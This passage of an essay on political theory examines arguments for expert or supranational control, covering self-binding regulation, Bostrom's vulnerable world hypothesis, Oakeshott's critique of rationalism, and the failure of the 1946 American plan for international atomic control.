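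This argument comes close to guardianship, because the waste stays dangerous whether or not a later parliament renews the mandate. But managing the waste requires only that competent people are always on duty, so a parliament could still dismiss the entire staff if it replaced them with other competent people without a gap. The argument therefore justifies a delegation that each generation has a duty to renew, and it assumes that later generations will care enough about the danger to do so.

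### Binding a government against temptation

A government may know what it ought to do next year and also know that it will be tempted to do something else. Suppose inspectors find a damaged part in a reactor just before winter, in an election year. If the reactor keeps running, it has a one in a thousand chance of an accident that would cost the country $100 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. Closing it for repairs costs $20 million in an ordinary winter and $200 million in a severe one, when other power is short. The country does best to close the reactor in an ordinary winter and run it in a severe one.

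Most of the damage would come after the election, so suppose that the government of the day counts only a tenth of the expected loss, or $10 million. It will then keep the reactor running every winter, because even the lower cost of closing is more than $10 million. An earlier government that foresees this can give the decision to a regulator with orders to close any damaged reactor.

Ministers will overrule the regulator if they gain more by doing so than they lose in political support. In an ordinary winter they would gain 20 − 10 = $10 million, and in a severe one 200 − 10 = $190 million. If overruling loses them no support, they do it every time and the delegation achieves nothing. If it requires a public vote in parliament that loses them support they value at $90 million, they do it only in a severe winter. The table shows the country's expected loss in millions of dollars, assuming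 nine ordinary winters for every severe one.

| Who can overrule the regulator | Ordinary winter | Severe winter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers, at no political cost | 100 (runs) | 100 (runs) | 100 |
| Ministers, at a political cost of 90 | 20 (closes) | 100 (runs) | 28 |
| Nobody | 20 (closes) | 200 (closes) | 38 |

The best political cost of overruling the regulator equals the part of the expected loss that ministers ignore, here 100 − 10 = 90. In general, if the expected loss is *L* and ministers count a share *s* of it, the best cost is (1 − *s*)*L*, because ministers will then overrule the regulator exactly when closing would cost the country more than *L*. In this example, permanent guardians do much better than ministers who can overrule freely, but worse than a regulator whom ministers can overrule with difficulty.

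A law alone cannot create that difficulty, because the legislature that passed it can repeal it. Fixed terms for regulators, courts that enforce the procedure, and voters who notice when ministers evade it all help. The difficulty can still be small. In 2025, a presidential order was enough to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reconsider its radiation rules.

Treaty partners can discourage a government from taking back what it has placed under shared control. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and other willing countries under a joint High Authority, to deprive them of the means to prepare another war against each other. A member that took back its mines would have damaged its trade and alarmed its neighbours. In *Nuclear Weapons Under Supranational Authority*, the philosopher Francis Cheneval (2024)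 uses this as his model for placing nuclear weapons under a common authority. The model is weaker for nuclear weapons, because a government that seized them back could use them to deter anyone who tried to punish it.

Self-binding justifies delegation only where the earlier and later governments want the same thing. In the example, the ministers' neglect of the accident is a weakness that they would regret. But if they sincerely believe that reliable electricity is worth the risk, they disagree with the regulator about politics, and they may have won an election on that position. The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses, tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens, the standard image of self-binding. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stressed that people who write constitutions are often binding others rather than themselves. A party about to lose power, for example, has good reason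 to describe its policy as a safeguard against temptation.

### When one failure could be fatal

Governments mostly regulate by learning from accidents, which works only if society survives them. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one so far by luck rather than by being especially careful.

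Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present state, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out a forbidden act, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

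The remedy depends on the danger. If anyone could make a city-destroying weapon in a kitchen, governments would need to intercept almost every attempt, which would mean watching everyone closely. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, domestic policing would not help, and only an authority able to restrain states would. For damage that builds up slowly from many small acts, such as emissions, governments could punish offenders afterwards and accept that a few would escape.

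Bostrom argues that waiting for clear evidence of a black ball may fail because the warning could leave too little time to act. Although both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A dangerous biological method might spread within days of publication, while a system to police its use would take years to build.

Small risks also accumulate. Cheneval gives the chance of getting through *n* occasions without disaster as (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, where *p* is the risk on each. At 1 percent a year, the chance of a century without disaster is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same, so it gives a reason to reduce the yearly risk rather than a prediction of what will happen.

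Bostrom himself describes the remedy's dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let a majority impose its views on every part of life. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, no rival state would remain to show that a better arrangement was possible. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever took control of it. He concludes that the hypothesis is a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but does not judge whether that reason outweighs the objections. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and also warns against relying too heavily on governance.

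This argument goes further towards guardianship than any other argument for expert control. If a single lapse would be fatal, a public with the power to dismiss the experts in charge could cause that lapse. Bostrom limits the power he has in mind to preventing acts that nearly everyone condemns, so people share its aim almost by definition. But people who agree that nobody should destroy civilisation can still disagree about which inventions threaten it and how much liberty to give up when a threat is only suspected.

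The same arithmetic applies to the guardians. If an authority that nobody could remove had a 1 percent chance each year of turning to tyranny, it would have about a 63 percent chance of doing so within a century, and its subjects would have no second attempt either. Bostrom partly answers this by proposing a surveillance system that cannot operate without the permission of several independent parties. That would make abuse harder, but any one of those parties could withhold permission in an emergency that left only hours to act.

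## What does it mean to say that a scheme treats politics as a technique?

The case for expert control rests on what experts know. Its classic critic, Michael Oakeshott, argued that the knowledge people need to run anything can never be fully written down. He published the argument in 1947, when a Labour government was planning much of the British economy, but he aimed it at almost every party of the day. If he was right, a scheme that depends on good enough rules will disappoint its designers, however well they understand the physics.

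### Two kinds of knowledge

In *Rationalism in Politics*, Oakeshott (1947) distinguishes technical from practical knowledge in every skilled activity. Technical knowledge is whatever someone could state exactly in rules, even if nobody has yet done so. A learner can get it from a book or a correspondence course. For example, the Highway Code contains the technique of driving on English roads, and a cookery book contains the technique of cookery. Practical knowledge exists only in use. A learner acquires it by working beside someone who has it, often without being able to say afterwards what they learned.

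Oakeshott remarks that nobody supposes a good cook knows only what is in the cookbook. A beginner who follows a recipe and simmers a tomato sauce for twenty minutes can still spoil it if the tomatoes are watery and the sauce needs forty. The recipe's author could add a line about watery tomatoes, but the beginner would still have to recognise one. Oakeshott thought the same of natural scientists, who follow rules of observation and verification but also pick up a sense of which lines of inquiry are worth pursuing and when the method is leading them astray.

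Oakeshott's central claim is that no activity relies on technical knowledge alone, least of all those that deal with people, such as medicine, diplomacy, military command and politics. He argued that a doctor needs practised judgement to diagnose a patient, so technique alone cannot tell the doctor what to do, and practice adds more than a good bedside manner. For the same reason, he denied that technical knowledge is simply knowledge of means and practical knowledge is knowledge of ends. Even if a government sets the goals and asks experts only for the means, their advice will still depend on judgement.

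Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that whether evidence affects a government's decision depends on timing, audience, feasibility and trust, and that an adviser cannot derive any of these from the evidence.

Oakeshott offered little proof beyond examples he expected readers to recognise. One appears in *Rationalism in Education* (2015), a reprinted extract from later in the essay. He wrote that intelligent civilians who became officers during the war learned the technique of command without much difficulty but always remained at a disadvantage beside regular officers. This is one man's impression, and regular officers also had years more training of every kind.

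This is not an objection to experts as such. An engineer who has run a reactor for twenty years has a great deal of practical knowledge, and Alvin Weinberg was describing an apprenticeship when he wanted each generation of nuclear guardians to train the next. But practical knowledge belongs to the activity in which someone acquired it, so running a reactor does not teach the engineer how to handle a negotiation between governments.

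### Certainty, perfection and uniformity

Rationalism, in Oakeshott's sense, is the belief that practical knowledge is not knowledge at all. He thought a wish for certainty drew people to it. Someone who knows nothing about a game can learn all its rules, but practical knowledge has no such clear beginning and end, so it looks like mere opinion. Oakeshott traced the wish to the early seventeenth century, when Francis Bacon hoped for a method of inquiry that would work "as if by machinery" and put all minds nearly on a level.

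In Oakeshott's view, even the certainty of a technique is an illusion, because the learner always brings knowledge that the rules do not supply. Someone who already plays several games will quickly learn another, while someone who had never encountered any kind of rule could hardly begin.

The Rationalist in politics sees government as a series of problems to solve. His model is the engineer, who begins by dismissing everything irrelevant to the task. Oakeshott called this treatment of politics as engineering "the myth of rationalist politics" and argued that it leads to a politics of perfection. The Rationalist can admit that a problem is too hard for him, but not that a political problem might have no rational solution. Because he thinks reason overcomes circumstances, he looks for the best solution rather than the best in the circumstances.

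The belief in a perfect solution is supposed to lead to uniformity, because a solution that is best whatever the circumstances is best everywhere, and letting anyone escape it would be tolerating irrationality. This does not follow for planners who build circumstances into their plans, as American regulators do with radiation limits and David Mitrany did with his single-task agencies. Oakeshott allowed for this by using the name Rationalism only for the combination of perfection and uniformity. His criticism therefore applies best to a single design for the whole world.

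Oakeshott listed the World State, "of H. G. Wells or anyone else", among the projects of Rationalism. In the same passage he mocked his generation's search for "an innocuous power which may safely be made so great" that it could control all the others. He did not name the international atomic authority that Americans had proposed a year earlier, but the description fits it well. He thought such projects used political machinery as a substitute for moral and political education.

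The rest of the list weakens the argument. It includes federalism, the revival of Gaelic, the Beveridge Report (the 1942 plan for British social insurance) and votes for women. Women had been voting in British elections for almost thirty years by then, without the harm that Oakeshott expected of Rationalism. A category that covers both votes for women and a world government doesn't help a reader tell a sound reform from an unsound one.

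Other writers of the time had similar doubts. In 1946 Morgenthau applied them to relations between states in *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics*, which Oakeshott reviewed two years later under the title "Scientific Politics".

### Why a rule cannot apply itself

Oakeshott's claim is hardest to answer when it is put as a regress, in which every attempt to meet a need creates the same need again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in the park. A lorry is plainly a vehicle, but someone has to decide whether the rule covers a child's tricycle, or an ambulance on its way to a patient.

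Immanuel Kant explained in 1793 why adding rules cannot remove the need to decide. A general rule covers a case only if someone judges that the case falls under it. A second rule could guide that judgement, but someone would then have to judge whether the second rule fits, and so on. Nobody can consult an endless series of rules, so at some point a person has to classify the case without one. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar argument against the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first, since people can consult a rule stupidly too.

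Imagine a treaty with the clause "No laboratory shall carry out dangerous research on viruses." A laboratory wants to find out which mutations would let a bird virus spread between mammals, so that vaccine makers can prepare. Its director calls the work protective, but a neighbouring government calls it dangerous. The parties therefore define research as dangerous if it is likely to make a virus spread more easily among people. They then disagree about what "likely" means, so they define it as a probability above 5 percent, as judged by an expert panel.

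Nobody has done this experiment before, so the parties tell the panel to go by the most similar past experiments. One member chooses experiments on the same virus, none of which produced a more contagious strain. Another chooses experiments that used the same method on other viruses, and one in eight of those produced one. The first estimate is below the limit and the second is well above it. To settle this by rule, the parties would have to state whether the virus or the method matters more, and only someone with experience of viruses could tell them when that rule was misleading.

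The drafters could instead choose something that a clerk can count. Viruses often adapt to a new host when researchers pass them from one animal to the next, so the clause might forbid passing a virus through more than ten animals in succession. A clerk would need almost no judgement to apply this clause, but the drafters would need a good deal to choose the number. Suppose that laboratories propose 200 experiments a year, of which 20 are dangerous, and that two possible limits would work as follows.

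| Limit | Experiments stopped | Dangerous ones stopped | Harmless ones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten animals | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Five animals | 90 | 19 | 71 |

The lower limit would stop four additional dangerous experiments, but also 36 additional harmless ones, some of which might have led to vaccines. No one can tell by counting animals whether that is worth it. Unusual cases will also require judgement. If a laboratory passes a virus through ten animals and sends it to a partner for ten more, someone has to decide whether that is one series or two.

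The regress refutes the claim that written rules can leave officials with nothing to decide. Rules can still guide officials, because people trained in the same practice agree about most cases, including the lorry. The regress also does not show that expert bodies will fail, since it applies equally to kitchens and post offices, which work well enough. The judgement needed to apply a rule is not always political. The panel's disagreement about similar experiments is scientific, and more experiments might end it, but the choice between five animals and ten is political because the people who would bear the risk may not be the people who would get the vaccines.

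### Making and acting

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt gave a different reason for thinking that politics cannot follow a design. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she distinguished making from acting. A carpenter can picture the table before he starts. He controls the wood, knows when he has finished, and can break the table up if he dislikes it. Someone who acts among other people starts something that they may continue, resist or use for their own purposes. He cannot be sure where it will end or take it back. Arendt thought that philosophers since Plato had tried to escape this uncertainty by treating politics as a kind of making, in which a ruler knows the design and everyone else carries it out.

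Her objection would apply to the virus treaty even if every word in it were clear. A laboratory director may split one experiment into two, each below the limit. A company may move its work to a country that has not signed. A rival government may suspect that the sponsors want the ban because they have already finished the research. If the parties revise the clause to deal with these responses, the director, the company and the rival government will respond to the revision too.

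Economists have an answer to this objection, because they design rules for people who respond to them. In one kind of sealed auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder gains nothing by offering less than the object is worth to him, and he may lose it, so he does best to bid its full worth. The designer allows for the bidders' freedom and still gets the intended result. But he knows roughly what they want, and they have agreed to take part. A government can leave a treaty or change its aims, and Arendt's point is strongest where nobody can hold the participants to the rules.

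Arendt thought people could deal with an uncertain future by making promises, which give others something to rely on without putting anyone in control. A treaty is a promise of this kind. A government that drafts a treaty treats politics as making only if it expects the treaty to work whether or not the other governments still want it to.

But she drew the boundaries of politics narrowly. In *The Roots of Conservatism*, the political theorist Pitkin finds in both Arendt and Oakeshott the fear that urgent material needs, especially those of the poor, will ruin political life. Pitkin replies that no issue is political or unpolitical by nature. Prices, religion or race become political when people make them a matter for public decision. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried about the reverse, governments that present public questions as technical ones. If Pitkin is right, nobody can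 draw up a permanent list of technical questions for experts. A limit on laboratory work may be treated as a technical detail for years, until an accident makes it an election issue.

### The record of planned schemes

Arendt and Oakeshott argued mostly from concepts, while the political scientist James C. Scott collected cases in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to replace mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, so that officials could calculate the amount of timber from tables. The first planting grew very well on soil that the old forest had built up, but later plantings often did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. The tables had left these out because they recorded only what the state could sell.

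Scott found the same pattern where officials reorganised people. Between 1973 and 1976 the Tanzanian government moved about five million people into planned villages, many by force. Farmers ended up far from their fields or on soils they did not know, and food production fell, though drought contributed. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the local skill that such plans leave out, an idea close to Oakeshott's practical knowledge. His everyday evidence of its importance was the work-to-rule strike, in which employees can bring a factory almost to a halt by doing only what the rule book requires.

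In his essay "Why I Am Not a Technocrat", the economist Glen Weyl used Scott's argument to criticize today's economists and engineers. He argued that their formal methods fall far short of capturing most of what policymakers need to know. People in low-income housing developments and workers facing powerful companies have much of this knowledge, he wrote, and experts who don't have to explain themselves to such people will fail on a large scale.

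In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains that such critics always discuss the same failures of top-down planning: Soviet collective farms, the new capital of Brasília and Robert Moses's New York roads. These disasters may attract attention because they are rare. He points out that a hostile writer could describe compulsory vaccination, the desegregation of American schools or the interstate highways in the same terms. The three failures also do not fit Weyl's definition of technocracy as rule by people selected on merit and trained in formal methods. Moses had no training in planning, nobody chose the Soviet leaders on merit, and the architect of Brasília did not build a trial village to compare with an ordinary one.

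Alexander is right that a collection of failures cannot show how often planning fails. If ten schemes in a thousand ended in disaster, a book about the ten would explain how those schemes failed and leave out the other 990. But Scott was explaining the worst disasters, not claiming that all planning fails. He blamed those disasters on a combination of four conditions: a state that simplifies society in order to administer it, great confidence in scientific design, a government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist.

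The successes Alexander cites mostly lacked the last of these. The British opponents of compulsory smallpox vaccination, whose rallies he mentions, won a right of conscientious objection in 1898. Protesters stopped some American highways, and by Alexander's account officials moved others to districts with less influence. The experts largely got their way in these cases, but other people in those countries could make them change course. The comparison suggests that a scheme's safety depends less on whether experts planned it than on whether outsiders can force them to correct it.

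Writers on both sides claim the coronavirus lockdowns as evidence. Scott Alexander lists them among policies that sound bad only when described in the critics' terms. James Alexander of Bilkent University suggests that Oakeshott might have called the response to the pandemic history's most remarkable case of rationalism. His essay opens *Rationalism in Politics* (2022), an issue of the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* marking the sixtieth anniversary of Oakeshott's book of the same name. He objects particularly to leaders who cited "the science" as an authority on what to do. Epidemiologists could estimate how many deaths a school closure would prevent, but, like scientists advising on a radiation limit, they could not measure whether that benefit outweighed the harm. This is a reason to distrust appeals to "the science", but it does not show that the leaders were wrong to close the schools, and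 a government that relied only on experience and tradition would have faced the same choice.

### Technologies without a tradition

Oakeshott advised politicians to draw on the traditions of their own society. Pitkin calls this advice meaningless where no worthwhile tradition exists, as in a colony whose rulers drew its borders without regard to the peoples inside them. A new technology may also lack a tradition to draw on. In 1945, for example, nobody had any practice in controlling atomic energy.

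Oakeshott thought that Rationalism spread because new rulers, classes and nations came to power without political experience and needed something they could learn quickly. Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* as a handbook for such a ruler. But in a passage that Pitkin quotes, Oakeshott adds that Machiavelli offered the prince "not only his book" but also himself, to make up for what the book could not supply.

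No one is a complete beginner, even with a new technology. By 1945 some officials had negotiated arms treaties, run explosives factories or inspected mines, and each had practised part of the task. But their experience could also mislead them. Before the war, governments had limited navies by counting battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. An atomic bomb is smaller and easier to hide. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, experience and judgement are fallible too. A new technology therefore makes both practical experience and written rules less reliable, and gives no general reason to prefer the rules.

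A further reply is that Oakeshott's Rationalist is a straw man. Few planners have believed that all knowledge can be put in a book, and the 1946 atomic plan repeatedly left matters to people with more experience. The Spectator (1962) called the essay brilliant but scornful, and said that most of Oakeshott's apparent victims had fallen for his provocations. James Alexander notes in Cosmos + Taxis that Oakeshott, paradoxically, opposed abstraction but could not stop producing it.

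Oakeshott wrote that he was describing Rationalism, not trying to refute it. He later became more balanced. *The Fate of Rationalism in Oakeshott's Thought* (2019), a blog post by Man Without Qualities, describes a manuscript from about 1952 in which Oakeshott presented European politics as a healthy balance between faith in what government can achieve and scepticism about it.

The straw-man reply is right about Oakeshott's portrait, but it does not defeat every use of the portrait. A planner who accepts that practical knowledge exists can still write a scheme with no room for it. Critics can therefore examine the scheme rather than the planner's beliefs. They can ask whether the people who run it may depart from its text when the text plainly does not fit, and who can stop them if they abuse that freedom.

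Oakeshott's followers also claim that Rationalists cannot learn from failure. An article from FEE, an American free-market foundation, illustrates this with a cook who responds to every spoiled dish by looking for a more rational recipe book. But cooks learn from better recipes, and regulators from better rules. The cook is at fault only if he would never doubt his method, however many dishes he spoiled. Pitkin finds the same stubbornness in Oakeshott. When a tradition breaks down, he blames people for abandoning it and never considers that they may have followed it faithfully and found that it did not work.

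### What written rules are good for

A serious drawback of practical judgement is that it can hide discrimination against people the judges dislike. Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten that in the 1920s the deans of American colleges decided that selection by examination was admitting too many Jews, so they began to assess each applicant's whole character instead. No single rejection proved discrimination, because the deans could always cite some personal quality, whereas outsiders would have noticed a change in a published pass mark.

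Rules can also be more accurate than experienced people. Alexander describes research in which a formula diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did. When researchers let doctors use the formula and overrule it, the doctors usually still did worse than the formula alone. This is strong evidence against the belief that practised judgement always improves a decision. But in diagnosis everyone agrees on the aim, and researchers can check the answers against known cases. A government choosing between the two limits on virus experiments has no agreed aim and no known cases to check its choice against.

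Pitkin makes the political version of this reply, arguing that an appeal to tradition helps only those whom the tradition already favours. Making an existing tradition more coherent would have made the oppression of slaves more systematic. She reports that Oakeshott saw only one convincing reason for giving women the vote, which was that society had already enfranchised them in most other respects. By that reasoning, a group that has won no concessions has no case for the first one. A declaration of rights, which Oakeshott despised as the foundation of a society, at least gives such a group something to appeal to besides custom.

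The desegregation of American schools, one of Alexander's examples, shows both the need for judgement and the value of exact rules. The Supreme Court ruled against segregation in 1954, and the next year ordered school districts to end it "with all deliberate speed". Local officials and judges, many of whom opposed the ruling, had to decide how fast that was. A decade after the ruling, only one or two in every hundred black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. In the later 1960s federal officials set numerical targets and threatened to withhold money, and the proportion rose quickly. The targets gave opponents less room to delay than the vague order had.

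In his later work, Oakeshott valued laws that leave citizens free to pursue their own purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with an image from Thomas Hobbes, who compared laws to hedges that keep travellers on the road without determining their destination. Oakeshott distrusted states organised to pursue a single common purpose, where law becomes a tool of management. He could have accepted a ban on certain virus experiments much more easily than an agency that owned every laboratory and directed its research.

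Accountability is another reason for written rules. Someone who breaks a published limit has to explain why, while someone who judged badly can claim the matter was difficult. Engin and colleagues argue that some government decisions must stay with people, even if machines might make them well, because somebody has to answer for them. Nobody can hold a rule book accountable either, so a government that adopts one still needs officials it can question and dismiss.

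Callahan's *Oakeshott on Rome and America* compares the Roman Republic, which relied almost entirely on "the way of the ancestors", with the United States and its written constitution. Despite their customs, the Romans went through a century of political violence and civil war. American judges still have to decide what "due process" requires, but the constitution also sets a president's term at four years, a limit anyone can check. The virus treaty could likewise keep its limit of ten animals for ordinary cases and send unusual ones to a panel that has to publish its reasons and whose members the governments can replace.

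## Did the 1946 plan fail because it treated politics as a technique?

The American plan for atomic energy is a real case for testing the objection, because its drafters wrote down their reasoning and the talks left a long record. Almost at once, TIME's *Atomic Age* (1946) called the proposal reasonable and technically sound, but added that "the best was not good enough", because no plan could work among sovereign nations in two camps that distrusted each other.

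On this view, the consultants answered the wrong question. That could be true without being why they failed, since their plan might have failed even if they had answered the right one.

### Power between states

Hans Morgenthau, a German lawyer who had emigrated to the United States nine years earlier, published *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* in 1946. He attacked the belief, which he found throughout American public life, that ignorance and poor institutions cause wars and that people can prevent wars the way engineers fix faults in a machine. He held that the desire for power is a permanent part of human nature, so states may fight even when they understand each other perfectly. For example, King Francis I of France reportedly said that he and Emperor Charles V agreed completely, since both wanted Milan.

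Russell (1991), in *Science Technology and Death in the Nuclear Age*, quotes Morgenthau's conclusion that politics is an art, and that mastering it takes wisdom and moral strength rather than "the rationality of the engineer". Morgenthau asserts more in his book than he proves. A 2016 essay on Morgenthau in the journal Ethics & International Affairs calls the book "a dogmatic tract", and it is hard to imagine evidence that would refute so broad a claim about human nature.

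His analysis of the American atomic proposal in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) is more useful, because it does not depend on that claim. He treated the proposal as a transfer of sovereignty, by which he meant the supreme authority to make and enforce law in a territory. He argued that two bodies cannot both have this authority in the same territory.

Suppose the proposed Atomic Development Authority wants to search a factory in the Urals and Moscow refuses. If the Authority can enter anyway, it has the final say in that factory, and whoever holds a majority on its board gains power over Soviet defences. If it cannot enter, control lasts only as long as Moscow consents. A charter's drafters could choose either arrangement, but they could not give the Authority control of the industry without some government losing power.

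Governments do share authority. The members of the European Union obey a court that none of them can overrule alone. But a member can leave without a war, as Britain did. An atomic authority would be worth little if a great power could leave whenever it liked, so the other members might have to fight to keep it in.

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made a similar argument against those who hoped that fear of the bomb would unite the world. In "The Illusion of World Government" (Foreign Affairs, 1949), he claimed that only a tyrant can create a government by decree, and that a government can do only a little to hold a community together. Courts and police work inside a country because most people there already feel they belong to it. He wrote that peoples had often united against a common enemy, but that history had no record of them uniting because they feared each other.

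Mutual fear has produced some agreements since. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But each kept its weapons and laboratories, so the treaty required much less of them than the 1946 plan would have. Niebuhr's argument counts against a shared authority over atomic energy, but it doesn't rule out bargains between governments that stay armed.

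George Kennan, the diplomat whose long telegram from Moscow in February 1946 had argued that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist, was ruder. That summer he met members of the atomic scientists' movement, which campaigned for international control, and reported to the State Department that "these people are as innocent as six-year-old maidens" in politics. Zaidi and Dafoe, who quote the report, also find that scientists predicted more accurately than the general in charge of the bomb project how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. But Kennan was largely right that the scientists were naive about what governments would agree to.

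The remark fits the five men who wrote the plan less well. Only one of them was a physicist. Another, the telephone executive Chester Barnard, had written a well-known book on management, *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), and appended a lecture about how much managers know but cannot put into words. Oakeshott could have agreed with most of that lecture. Two years after the plan, Barnard (1948), in *Atomic Energy Control*, told students at Dartmouth College that he had once had enough material on the subject for thirty hours of lectures, and that he also wanted to discuss "the business of getting a plan adopted". So he knew that adoption was a separate task, which he and his colleagues had handed to someone else.

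### What Stalin wanted

If Stalin would have refused any plan, the faults of the 1946 plan cannot explain its failure. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership put its bomb project under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. The American consultants began work only the following January. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Stalin was by then fully committed to a Soviet bomb and unlikely to accept any form of international control.

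Much of what is known about the Soviet side comes from the historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). He quotes Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. By this account, Stalin's refusal depended partly on what he expected of the Americans. But this is one man's recollection in old age, and Stalin did not explain himself to his diplomats.

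In Holloway's account, the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". He had grounds for this, since the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations. Foreign inspectors would also have learned where the Soviet plants were, which could have helped the American air force target them with atomic bombs.

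In 1948 the sociologist Edward Shils gave a very different explanation. He argued in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that the Soviet leaders did not grasp what the bomb could do. They had learned of its power mostly from a capitalist press that they believed was dishonest. National pride made it hard for them to credit a foreign weapon with the defeat of Japan. They might also have reasoned that the Americans would never offer to give up the bomb if it were really so terrible.

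Evidence that has come out since contradicts Shils. Zaidi and Dafoe cite an estimate that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one. The Soviet secret police had the official American account of the bomb project translated and 30,000 copies printed. Shils had made the mistake that Morgenthau described, concluding that a government must lack information when it refused what seemed plainly to be in its interest.

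Shils's record of the talks is more valuable than his theory because it shows the Soviet position changing. On 18 February 1947 Gromyko submitted twelve amendments to the commission's report, and one implied that an international body could manage existing plants. Agreement seemed possible until 5 March, when he called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Shils took this to mean that the Soviet government was only then making up its mind. It may equally have been playing for time, and Soviet work on the bomb continued throughout the talks.

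### The order of the steps

Even a Soviet government that wanted control had reason to refuse terms that opened its territory to surveyors while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made this complaint to Truman in July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

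The difficulty arises in any agreement that the parties carry out in stages. Suppose a government that takes the first step gains *g* if the other side completes the exchange and loses *c* if the other side stops halfway. Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance of completion. The step is worth taking only if *pg* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*c* + *g*). If the Soviet Union would lose three times as much from a breakdown as it would gain from the finished agreement, it should open its mines only if it thinks the Americans are more than 75 percent likely to give up their bombs. Gromyko's plan, which put American disarmament first, required the same kind of confidence from Washington.

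Making concessions in smaller steps would require less trust. If each side made a tenth of them at a time and could stop when the other did, the loss from a breakdown at the first step would be only 0.3*g*. The required chance would then fall to 0.3/1.3, or about 23 percent. Shils called it "a serious omission" that the Americans and their allies never tried to work out a compressed timetable, in which the United States would disarm soon, while other countries were coming under control.

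But some concessions cannot be divided. For example, surveyors who have found a secret plant cannot forget where it is. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. And no timetable helps if *g* is negative, meaning that a government would rather have its own bomb than see the agreement completed. Stalin's conduct suggests that he had this preference.

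### Baruch's veto

Baruch himself added to the plan the demand that no great power be able to veto its own punishment. Some American analysts had warned early on that no proposal would be accepted unless it left the veto alone.

The demand would also have achieved little. General McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, pointed out that using force against a great power means war, whether that power has resisted with arms or with a veto. If the Soviet Union broke the agreement, the other states would have to decide whether to fight it, and a vote in New York would not make that decision easier. Threats and private bargains could also have swayed the votes. Shils judged the demand unimportant in principle and unwise in practice.

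In the autumn Baruch proposed a compromise. There would be no veto for offences that the treaty defined in advance, and the usual rules would apply to others. The French and Canadian delegates were unimpressed. At the end of December 1946 the British delegate, Sir Alexander Cadogan, who seldom disagreed with the Americans, said he had hoped that different wording might win unanimous approval. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto question was vital, and he could not easily take that back.

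The objection also fits Baruch's demand, even though his circle thought scientists too rigid for politics. He used a voting rule where the consultants had used an engineering design, but both were attempts to settle in writing what governments would do in a crisis that none of them had yet faced.

The American delegation had domestic political reasons to seek a large Soviet concession. Any treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and such a concession would have made it easier to persuade senators to give up the bomb. The delegation therefore had to satisfy both the Soviet government and the Senate, and terms that pleased one were likely to offend the other. A better design of the Authority could not have removed that difficulty.

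The men with the most political experience did not do noticeably better than the consultants. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had already served as Secretary of State. In 1945 he considered offering atomic information in exchange for more liberal government inside the Soviet Union, an idea that Zaidi and Dafoe call a complete misunderstanding of Soviet preferences. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had been a senator for ten years, yet he turned powerful members of Congress against him by leaving them out of his atomic diplomacy. If the problem had been too much technique and too little political skill, these two should have been able to avoid it.

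### Secrecy, spies and Europe

Secrecy delayed serious thought about control until the autumn of 1945, because almost nobody had known about the bomb. It also hid from American officials how strong their position was. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs against Soviet cities, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal, by then chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, told him how few there were.

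General Groves, who controlled most of the secrets, assured the government that the Soviet Union was many years from a bomb. Secrecy rules prevented scientists who disagreed from arguing with him openly. Officials who believed him had little reason to make painful concessions in 1946, since they could expect to negotiate from strength for another decade or more.

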